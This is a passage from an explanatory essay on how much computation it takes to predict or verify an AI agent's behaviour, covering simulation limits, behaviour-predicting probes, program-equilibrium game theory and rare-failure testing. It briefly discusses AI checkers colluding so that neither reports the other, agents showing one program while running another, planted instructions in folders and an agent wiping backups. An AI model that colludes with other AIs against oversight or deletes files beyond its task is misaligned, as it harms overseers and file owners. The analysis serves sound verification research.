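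The theorem does not say how much computation it takes to predict one particular program. Zwirn and Delahaye recount that for any Turing machine, another machine does the same job in a tenth or a hundredth of the steps, plus the time to read the input. The faster machine packs several symbols into one, so each step does more work, much as a chip does when it handles more bits at once. They also point out that the fastest program for a single finite computation is one that just prints the answer, like the trivial algorithms in the previous section. So no theorem of this kind can show that tonight's tidying job is unpredictable.

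### Lloyd's deciders and his lunch

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same argument to decisions. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, defines a decider as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no. He assumes that a computer could simulate the process, and counts silence after T steps as "no". He numbers the deciders and the problems, and writes f(d, k) for the answer that decider d gives to problem k. Then he defines

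g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

If a machine could compute f within the time limit, it could also compute g. Then g would be one of the numbered deciders, and it would contradict itself when given its own number. So any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. The same limit applies to a decider that answers questions about its own future decisions.

Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free. Even in a deterministic world, they cannot in general know what they will decide until they have finished deciding. He proposes a test in which people or machines ask themselves whether they make decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning, and whether they can model their own behaviour. Anyone who answers yes to all three but cannot predict their own decisions is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails the test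 because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd suggests that a smartphone's operating system might pass.

Lloyd claims in his introduction that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it. His proof shows only that, for any given prediction method, there is a decision the method fails to predict quickly, which doesn't establish the claim about averages. He gives a counterexample in the appendix. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, because she had some experience of him and didn't need a method that worked for every decider.

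He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring a woman's neural signals might know her decision before she does. This would not affect his theorem, which concerns methods that work for everybody.

### Processes with and without shortcuts

Some processes have a formula that gives a later state without computing the states in between. A frictionless pendulum of length L, released from a small angle A, is at the angle A cos(t√(g/L)) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A simulation in steps of a millisecond takes 3.6 million steps to find the angle after one hour, and twice as many to find it after two. The formula takes one evaluation in either case.

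In 1985 Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such formula, and that the only way to learn their state after n steps is to go through all n. He called this computational irreducibility. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change together at each step. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

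Zwirn and Delahaye start each rule from a single black cell. After n steps the row can be 2n + 1 cells wide, and computing every row up to that point takes about n² updates, or a million for n = 1,000. Rule 158 doesn't require computing every row. If 1 stands for black, each even-numbered row n consists of n/2 copies of the block 1110 followed by a final 1, so anyone can write down row 1,000 directly, in 2,001 symbols. Nobody has found such a regularity in the pattern produced by rule 30, or in that of rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can.

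*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that, under a strict version of Wolfram's definition, a program might count as a shortcut just because it goes through slightly different states from the system's, even if it saves no time. Zwirn and Delahaye fix this. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach it. They call f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n produces, in order, data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ such that one fixed program can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in a time that is negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step.

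From this they prove that an irreducible process has no shortcut. Any program that computes f(n) can be turned into a step-by-step simulation by pausing it each time it produces one of the rᵢ and converting that rᵢ into the true state f(i). The conversions add negligible time. The resulting simulation cannot be faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation, so the original program cannot be significantly faster either.

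They have not proved that any specific process meets the definition. Their candidates include rules 30 and 110, the nth prime number and 2^n written in decimal. The last looks like a mistake, because repeated squaring reaches 2^1024 in ten multiplications instead of 1,024 doublings, and with fast multiplication, squaring takes far fewer steps than doubling when n is large. Competent people can therefore judge a process irreducible when it has a shortcut.

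No one has proved that a language model's runs are irreducible. The model has to produce each token before it can compute the next, as in Wolfram's examples of irreducible processes, but this dependence doesn't prove that a run has no shortcut. Each row of rule 158 also depends on the row before it, yet when the automaton starts from a single black cell, a formula gives any row directly.

### Time and memory

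A program can reuse memory but not time, as Communications of the ACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* explains. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a Turing machine's computation of T steps never needs more than about √(T log T) cells of memory. The previous bound, from the 1970s, was T / log T. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound from 25 billion cells to about 6 million. Williams found the result so improbable that he put the proof aside, and two months later he set out to prove himself wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025).

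The method divides the run into blocks of b steps. To compute the end of one block, the simulator needs the results of only a few earlier blocks, namely the previous one and those that last wrote on the stretches of tape now in use. These dependencies form a tree, with the end of the run at the root and the starting state at the leaves. Storing the results along one branch would take about T cells. Williams instead uses an algorithm by Cook and Mertz that recomputes results as they become necessary and uses the same memory at every level of the tree. The total comes to about

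b + (T/b) log b

cells, which is smallest when b is about √(T log T). Nobody can compute in advance which stretches of tape a program will visit, as *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) also notes. The simulator therefore tries one possible pattern of movements after another and rejects each one that the computation contradicts.

This recomputation takes an enormous amount of time. Williams estimates that a single operation on a block of b steps takes time 2 to a power proportional to b. When b is 6 million, that is a number with nearly two million digits. A verifier with a small machine could in principle emulate a much larger one this way, but would never get the result.

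Even the saving in memory would be of little use for a language model, because the bound covers only working memory. It excludes the input, which the simulator must be able to reread at any time. The weights are part of the input, so the verifier would still have to store all 800 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Williams's proof covers circuits, as well as machines whose memory accesses are easy to compute in advance, as they roughly are in a conventional network's forward pass. He does not know how to extend it to ordinary random-access computers, which run an agent's tools and let a program jump to any address.

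The theorem is more useful to a verifier for the limit it implies on how quickly a program's behaviour can be predicted. Williams derives from it that no Turing machine can decide in much less than k² steps, for every program and input, whether the program will halt without using more than k cells of memory. This is one of very few proven lower bounds on the time such predictions take, and it is probably far too low, since the known general methods take time exponential in k.

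### From the hardest program to a trained network

In the LessWrong dispute, the advocate of simulation claimed that no general method can predict an arbitrary program with less computation than running it. The time hierarchy theorem more or less supports him. But to conclude that a verifier must emulate a given AI, one also has to show that this AI is among the hard cases, and the theorem offers no help with that. Opposite is hard to predict because it contains the predictor and contradicts it. The file-tidying agent contains no predictor, unless somebody gives it one. (The next section takes up systems that do predict their verifiers.)

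Asking for less detail does not by itself make prediction easier. Opposite prints only one word, yet predicting that word takes too much computation. Zwirn and Delahaye likewise allow for irreducible processes whose state at each step is either 0 or 1. Whether a verifier can save computation depends on the system and on whether some of its steps don't affect the answer.

Language models do contain such steps. A conventional model spends the same computation on every token, whether it is choosing the next move in a difficult proof or completing "The capital of France is". *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) describes early exit, a way to avoid some of this computation. A model is a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. With early exit, the program computes a confidence score after an intermediate layer. If the score passes a threshold,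 the program takes the token from that layer and skips the rest.

Deciding when to stop also takes a lot of computation. To check whether the network has settled on a token, the program has to work out which token it would produce now. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) explains that this takes a large multiplication against the whole vocabulary. In the model from the discussion of attention above, with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one layer takes about 1.75 × 10^9 FLOP per token. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, one check takes 2 × 8,192 × 128,000, or about 2.1 × 10^9 FLOP, which is more than the layer it might save. A program that checked after every layer would more than double its computation on the tokens that need all 80.

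Skipping layers for one token also affects later tokens. Each layer processes a token using the internal states of earlier tokens at that layer, and a token that skipped the upper layers has no state there. The program must use a substitute, so the computation is no longer an exact emulation, and small differences can grow as the text continues.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

People often predict the result of a computation that they could not carry out themselves. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. An amateur playing against it could not have predicted its moves, since he would have had to be as good at chess as Deep Blue, but he could have been almost certain that it would win.

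Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot work out what characters much cleverer than themselves would do. As a system becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure of its individual actions and more sure of their outcome. This is an exception to the idea that predicting a run takes as much computation as the run itself, since the forecast that Deep Blue will win takes almost no computation and is nearly always right.

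The forecast depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess, and its record showed that it did. Someone who knew only its hardware and search speed could not have predicted whether it would try to win or lose. With an advanced AI, the purpose is often what the verifier wants to establish, and a forecast that assumes the purpose cannot be used to verify it.

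Even when an agent's goal is known, the actions it takes to reach that goal may be dangerous. Suppose the company tells its agent to free 200 gigabytes of disk space. Experience with the agent may justify near certainty that the space will be free by morning, but that forecast is equally correct whether the agent removes duplicate videos or wipes the only backup. In chess, the winner's choice of moves rarely matters to anyone else because the rules allow only legal moves. A company's file system has no such rules unless somebody writes them into the wrapper.

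### Draft models and self-prediction

The most widely used low-compute predictors of language models are smaller language models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model processes all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it would not have chosen. Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens at a time, and each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right. One pass then yields (1 − 0.8^5) / (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4, tokens on average. Runs finish sooner because a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and each fetch now serves several tokens.

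Speculative decoding lets a verifier run an exact emulation faster, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The large model still processes every token in the output, and running the draft model and checking its wrong guesses add more computation.

The verifier could save nearly all the computation by dropping the large model and using only the draft model, but small errors would add up. If the two models agree on 99.9% of tokens, independently each time, they have a 37% chance of agreeing on all of 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Some of the disagreements could matter a great deal, because on many systems the commands to move a file and to delete it differ by only a couple of letters.

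A company could also ask the agent what it would do. A 200-token reply takes about a thousandth of the computation of the 200,000-token job. Lloyd's argument rules out a system that always answers such questions correctly and faster than it would act, but a system might still answer most of them correctly. This method is weak because the reply comes from a different run on a different input. If asked whether it would ever wipe a backup, the model produces a likely continuation of that question, which need not match what the same weights produce at step 80 of a job, after a long series of listings and error messages.

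### Probes that read the answer early

Lloyd's neuroscientist has a counterpart in machine learning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested whether a model's behaviour can be predicted from its internal state before it writes anything. They had Llama3.1-8B, a small model with 32 layers, answer questions by writing an explanation and then choosing an answer. They recorded the output of the 18th layer at the last token of the question. On these recordings they trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, to predict which answer the model would choose.

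The probes did better than chance on every set of questions, but their accuracy varied a great deal, so Ashok and May used only their more confident predictions. On a separate set of examples, they looked for a confidence threshold above which the probe's predictions matched the model's behaviour at least 90% of the time. If the probe's confidence on a new question passed the threshold, they stopped the model and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Otherwise they let the model finish.

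This method cut computation by 65% on average across 27 sets of classification questions, and by 4.7% in the worst case. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points, and it rose slightly on average. On average, probes trained on some datasets and used on others of the same kind saved 81% of the computation and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. A probe usually needed fewer than 1,000 training examples.

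| What the probe had to predict | Share of cases in which it gave a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusal of malicious requests (WildJailbreak) | 83% |
| Refusal of unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | 44% |
| Refusal of unanswerable questions (KnownUnknown) | 15% |
| Whether the model would be confident in its answer | typically about 4% |

On the three refusal tasks, when the probes gave a prediction, it matched the model's behaviour more than 90% of the time. Ashok and May also found that probes worked better on larger models, which suggests the method might work on the systems that verifiers worry about most.

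The loss of 1.4 points makes the probe look better for verification than it is. It measures correct answers to the questions, whereas a verifier wants to know what the model will do, right or wrong. If the probe predicts the right answer when the model would have given a wrong one, the loss shrinks even though the probe has mispredicted the model. The relevant number is the rate of agreement with the model, which the threshold was set to keep at about 90%.

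The 65% saving counts forward passes, and a model processes a whole prompt in one pass. But each prompt token takes about as many FLOP as a reply token. For the ordinary query of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a probe at the 18th of 32 layers would still need the first 18 layers for all 8,000 input tokens. That is half of the query's total FLOP, so even a probe that never abstained could save at most half.

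### Which cases the predictors miss

The refusal experiment comes closest to a safety check. Out of 1,000 requests like those in WildJailbreak, the probe would predict the outcome of about 830, and the other 170 would need a full run. With agreement just above 90%, as many as 80 of the 830 predictions could be wrong. The predictions would be very useful to a developer who wants a rough idea of how often a new model refuses, but not to somebody who has to make sure that the model never helps with a dangerous request, because the 80 errors might include every case in which it does.

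Ashok and May also found that a probe was more likely to mispredict the model on questions the model itself was likely to get wrong. Accuracy hardly suffered, because the probe's mistakes often replaced answers that were already incorrect. But a verifier needs to predict those incorrect answers too, since the model's mistakes are among the things a check is meant to find. The probes also failed when the prediction depended on knowledge the model lacked, such as whether its answer would be incorrect. Whether a deletion will do damage often depends on such facts, for example whether the other copy of a file is corrupt.

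Predictions were somewhat worse for longer outputs, though the correlation was weak, and all these outputs were short compared with an agent's. In a job of 100 steps, what the agent does at step 80 depends on the listing the file server returned at step 79. That listing does not exist when the job starts, so no reading of the model's internal state at that point can include it. A verifier could apply a probe at every step, but it would have to run the job up to that step first, and would save only the computation needed to generate the next command.

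Rare behaviour causes a further difficulty, because a probe learns from examples. If the agent wipes a backup in one run out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a training set of 1,000 runs contains no such case. The probe then has nothing to learn from, and the threshold has nothing to catch. The guarantee behind the threshold also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it. An outsider who plants malicious instructions in a folder is deliberately breaking that assumption. (Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights, without waiting for examples, and a later section describes their results.)

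A predictor that takes little computation can still help a verifier decide which runs to emulate in full. If a probe abstains on a run, the verifier knows to emulate that run. Ashok and May's probes abstained most on the tasks where prediction was hardest. The verifier can also emulate a random sample of the runs for which the probe made confident predictions, to measure how often those predictions are wrong. For common behaviour this takes a few hundred runs. For behaviour as rare as the lost backup, the sample would have to be so large that the verifier might as well emulate the runs without a probe.

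## When two systems of equal power try to check each other

The verifier may also be an AI. Suppose the company's file-tidying agent shares a drive with a supplier's agent of the same size. Each agent can make the effort to look after the other firm's files while it tidies, or delete them to make room for its own. Each would benefit from knowing what the other intends before it chooses, and each has enough computing power to emulate the other. But each agent's choice may depend on what it learns from emulating the other.

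### The regress

If agents A and B both follow the rule "emulate the other agent; if it looks after my files, look after its files; otherwise delete them", neither ever finishes, however fast its computer is. To finish, A has to emulate B's whole run, which contains an emulation of A, which contains an emulation of B, and so on. A's run includes all of B's and at least one step of its own, so it must be longer than B's. By the same reasoning, B's run must be longer than A's, and no finite lengths satisfy both conditions.

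The regress occurs only if both agents emulate each other. If B decides without looking at A, A can emulate B with about as much computation as B's own run takes, and respond to B's decision. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), that the rule also works if one player commits to it first. The second player then knows that if it cooperates, the first will too.

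### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation would give each 2. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

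In another version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Cooperation becomes possible because changing programs may also change what the opponent does. The game needs a rule for programs that never finish, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting them as defecting. Under that rule, A and B above would both defect.

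### Comparing the code

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it back to papers from 1984, 1988 and 1998. If B submits this program, A gets 2 points by submitting the same program and at most 1 with any other, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

This check takes very little computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 800 gigabytes of weights make 10^11 eight-byte blocks, so comparing two such sets of weights takes about as many operations as processing one token. But any difference between the programs breaks the equilibrium. Critch notes that two such programs defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python, or if one has an extra comment. The designers have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is unlikely if the company and the supplier build their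 agents separately.

Looser comparisons are open to cheating. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

An equilibrium of this kind can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome the players can reach, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 1.2 points and the second 2.4. The first still has no reason to change, since switching to a different program would earn it at most 1 point.

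### Simulating with a chance of stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that uses randomness to end the regress. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the input and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, they produce a chain of runs, each inside the one before. The chain ends at the first run with probability ε, at the second with probability (1 − ε)ε, and so on, so the average number of runs is

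1·ε + 2·(1 − ε)ε + 3·(1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs, the original and 99 simulations. If each run took as much computation as the tidying job, a chain of that length would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if their code differs in ways that do not affect behaviour.

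A larger ε saves computation but lets defectors score more. Against an opponent that always defects, the program averages 1 − ε points and the defector 1 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the defector gets 1.02, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating. If ε is 0.4, the chain averages 2.5 runs, but the defector gets 1.8 and the program 0.6. With these payoffs, the opponent does better by cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

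The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times as a weakness of this program. At an ε of 0.01, about one chain in 150 goes beyond 500 runs, so any time limit will sometimes cut off a program that would have cooperated. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, called the back-and-forth wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that software could analyse the two programs first, determine that every chain must end in cooperation, and skip the simulations. For programs this simple, the analysis would take very little computation.

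With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate that if each program simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is nearly two for small ε, so the process may never stop. Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses that count as its depth. It passes shortened lists to the programs it simulates, which puts them at smaller depths, so the process ends with probability 1. A simulated program cannot determine from its list that it is in a simulation, so it cannot use the list to cooperate only when simulated.

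### Löb's theorem

A program can also look for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to get stuck just as two simulators do, each waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

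Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Löb's theorem is that if such a system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it also proves P.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof and cooperates without simulating the other.

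The theorem looks like a conjuring trick, but its proof is short. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true." The system reasons as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then "S has a proof" also has a proof, because a system of this kind can verify its own proofs. Combining the two gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, P is true if it has a proof. So if S has a proof, P is true.
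3. That is exactly the content of S, so the system has now proved S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true.

### How long the proofs are

The original FairBot searches proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters. He proved that two such bots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold, which he does not specify. The proof they need is short compared with a large k, because most of it is the same for every k and the rest grows only in proportion to the number of digits in k.

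Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. He gives each program an extra allowance of characters, which has to grow faster than the length of the opponent's code. For an opponent with 800 gigabytes of weights, the allowance would probably be trillions of characters. An allowance that large guarantees cooperation, but a smaller one might also work.

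Finding a proof by brute force is far harder than writing one down, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 characters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the search finite but impractical. They use Lean, a proof-checking program, to prove theorems about what such programs would do instead of running the searches. A designer could spare real agents most of the search by supplying the proof, since checking a proof takes much less work than finding it.

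### What such a proof establishes

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. This is closer to a test of intention, because it covers how the opponent treats another program. If the opponent is a FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that the FairBot will fail to find a proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this without assuming its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system that includes the assumption.

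When proof searches have a length limit, two equally powerful programs may be unable to check each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a k-character search fails can take more than k characters. One of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular named program, and cooperates if it finds none. It would cooperate with FairBot. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove this within its own k characters, which means proving that an equally large search fails. Whether it can depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so nobody knows whether FairBot would cooperate or defect.

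The proof in FairBot's case also helps cause the behaviour it predicts. A program could instead defect if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. Löb's theorem applies in the same way, so two such programs with a large enough k defect against each other. They are as open as FairBot and reason as well, but the outcome is the opposite because their designers had them search for a proof of a different statement.

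### Wolpert's limit on mutual prediction

None of these programs has to predict everything about its opponent, and the physicist David Wolpert proved that no two machines can predict everything about each other. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a single mathematical description of devices that observe, predict or remember. Somebody sets up a device for a question, and it answers yes or no. One device "infers" another if, for every yes-or-no question about the other's answer, it has a setup that guarantees a correct reply. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two "distinguishable" devices can infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

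The reason is a two-sided version of the diagonal argument in the previous section. Suppose A must answer "Will B answer yes?" and B must answer "Will A answer no?" A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they are different, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The result holds regardless of the laws of physics, chaos, or the devices' relative power, so it applies even if one machine is a million times faster than the other. It rules out only the case where each device is guaranteed to answer every question about the other correctly. A might still always predict B while B fails to predict A, or each might predict the other nearly all the time. Two FairBots also avoid the contradiction, because each checks whether the other will cooperate, and "yes" is the correct answer for both.

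### Hidden code and trained networks

The supplier may offer its agent only as a service and keep the code secret. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent might be. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Testing an agent on a fixed set of inputs doesn't prevent this, because the supplier could still change how the agent behaves on other inputs.

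They also ran an experiment with eight known programs, varying how much a signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent's identity. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When a signal based on behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. If programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These figures come from a very small model, and real agents would not have a list of eight possible opponents to choose from.

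This cooperation may be undesirable for a human overseer. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AIs that people have set to check each other. Cooperation between them could mean that neither reports the other, so letting them read each other's code could make them worse checkers.

Even an agent that shows its code may not be running it. If the supplier displays FairBot and secretly runs a program that always defects, the company's FairBot cooperates and gets nothing. Critch's argument that nobody can exploit FairBot holds only if the code it reads is the code that runs. (A later section describes ways to prove which program produced an output.)

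The proof-based approach is harder to apply to trained networks. Cooper and colleagues say proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, and Oesterheld asks "what programs can one really prove things about?" Simulating an opponent does not require understanding it, but does require its weights and, on average, 1/ε runs. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs that two agents might have about each other. He doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, and without such a result there would be no reason to expect two agents to reach cooperation this way.

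### Language models that hand in programs

A language model can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a program to play for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify such programs. They also had models submit programs against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive.

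In these games the opponent reads the submitted program, which can be short enough to analyse, and doesn't need the model's weights. The company and the supplier could similarly have their agents exchange small programs that control every deletion on the shared drive. Each side could then check the other's program before letting it run. Like the rule in the tidying agent's wrapper, the check would cover only deletions.

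## How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even if a thousand trial runs of the file-tidying agent all end well, it may still wipe a backup once in ten thousand jobs. A clean record puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate, but making that bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in a failure, and that no run affects another. The chance that n runs in a row all end well is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

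(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure therefore give a bound of about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n runs fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

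A run of 100,000 tokens, half the length of the tidying job, takes 10^16 FLOP on a model that needs 10^11 FLOP per token.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 1 in 10^7 | 30 million | 3 × 10^23 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 3 billion | 3 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than the figure in the last line. Rates this low matter because models are run so many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day and does harm once in a million will do harm about once a day.

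Storing the first 99 steps of a job and repeating only the last would save most of this computation. But every run would then start from the same 99 steps, so the bound would apply only to the last step of that one job.

A verifier who doesn't know what kind of failure to look for needs a larger sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They assumed their audit would notice any kind that turned up at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. The 3 in the rule then becomes 20. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the lowest rate they could rule out was 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000.

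### What the rule assumes

Above all, the rule assumes that test runs come from the same distribution as real runs. If testers fill their test folders with ordinary office documents, even a billion clean runs give no bound for folders in which an outsider has planted instructions. Taking test inputs from real use may not be enough either. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, yet one misbehaviour was still 21 times as common after release as they had forecast, apparently because their test set-up differed from the live service.

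The bound also applies only to the average failure rate. That rate could be 1 in 10^7 over all jobs but 1 in 10,000 on a type of job that makes up a thousandth of the total, and a customer who runs only that type would face the higher rate.

Somebody also has to recognise each failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 runs produces 3,000 false alarms over 30 million runs, and people have to check them all before they can report that no failures were found.

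Finally, the system has to stay the same. Retraining a model to remove a fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again from zero.

### Aircraft software

Engineers ran into this limit with software that flies aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates it for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours, on average, between failures. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

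They then checked whether other methods would require less testing. One of these, the reliability growth model, extrapolates from the failure rates observed as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six removals. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

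Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on about 3 inputs in 10^12. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, some of the 27 versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are. The same objection applies to a company that has three language models vote on every deletion, and it may be stronger there because developers train their models on much the same text.

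Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing become 16 months. The nightly tidying job is slow in this sense, and a data centre can run thousands of nights at once. So for an AI agent, the obstacle is more the amount of computation than the number of years.

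Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit from the other direction, by calculating what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A clean record therefore gives even odds of another clean period of the same length. A company that wants 99% confidence that its next million jobs will all be clean needs about 99 million clean tests, so testing the system takes far more computation than using it.

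An observer who already has good reason to trust the system needs less evidence. However, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure must more or less believe that it will before testing begins. They also considered whether the developer's record could justify that belief. If a method has produced n good systems out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI company whose first nine models were safe, that is 10/11, leaving about a 9% chance that the tenth is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the tenth model is the same sort of product as the other nine.

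### How engineers responded

Regulators mostly went on demanding very low failure rates and accepted other evidence for them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) paraphrased the position of DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software: since nobody can prove the required rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". In practice, this method is a list of good engineering habits, which grows stricter as the software becomes more critical. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also concedes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

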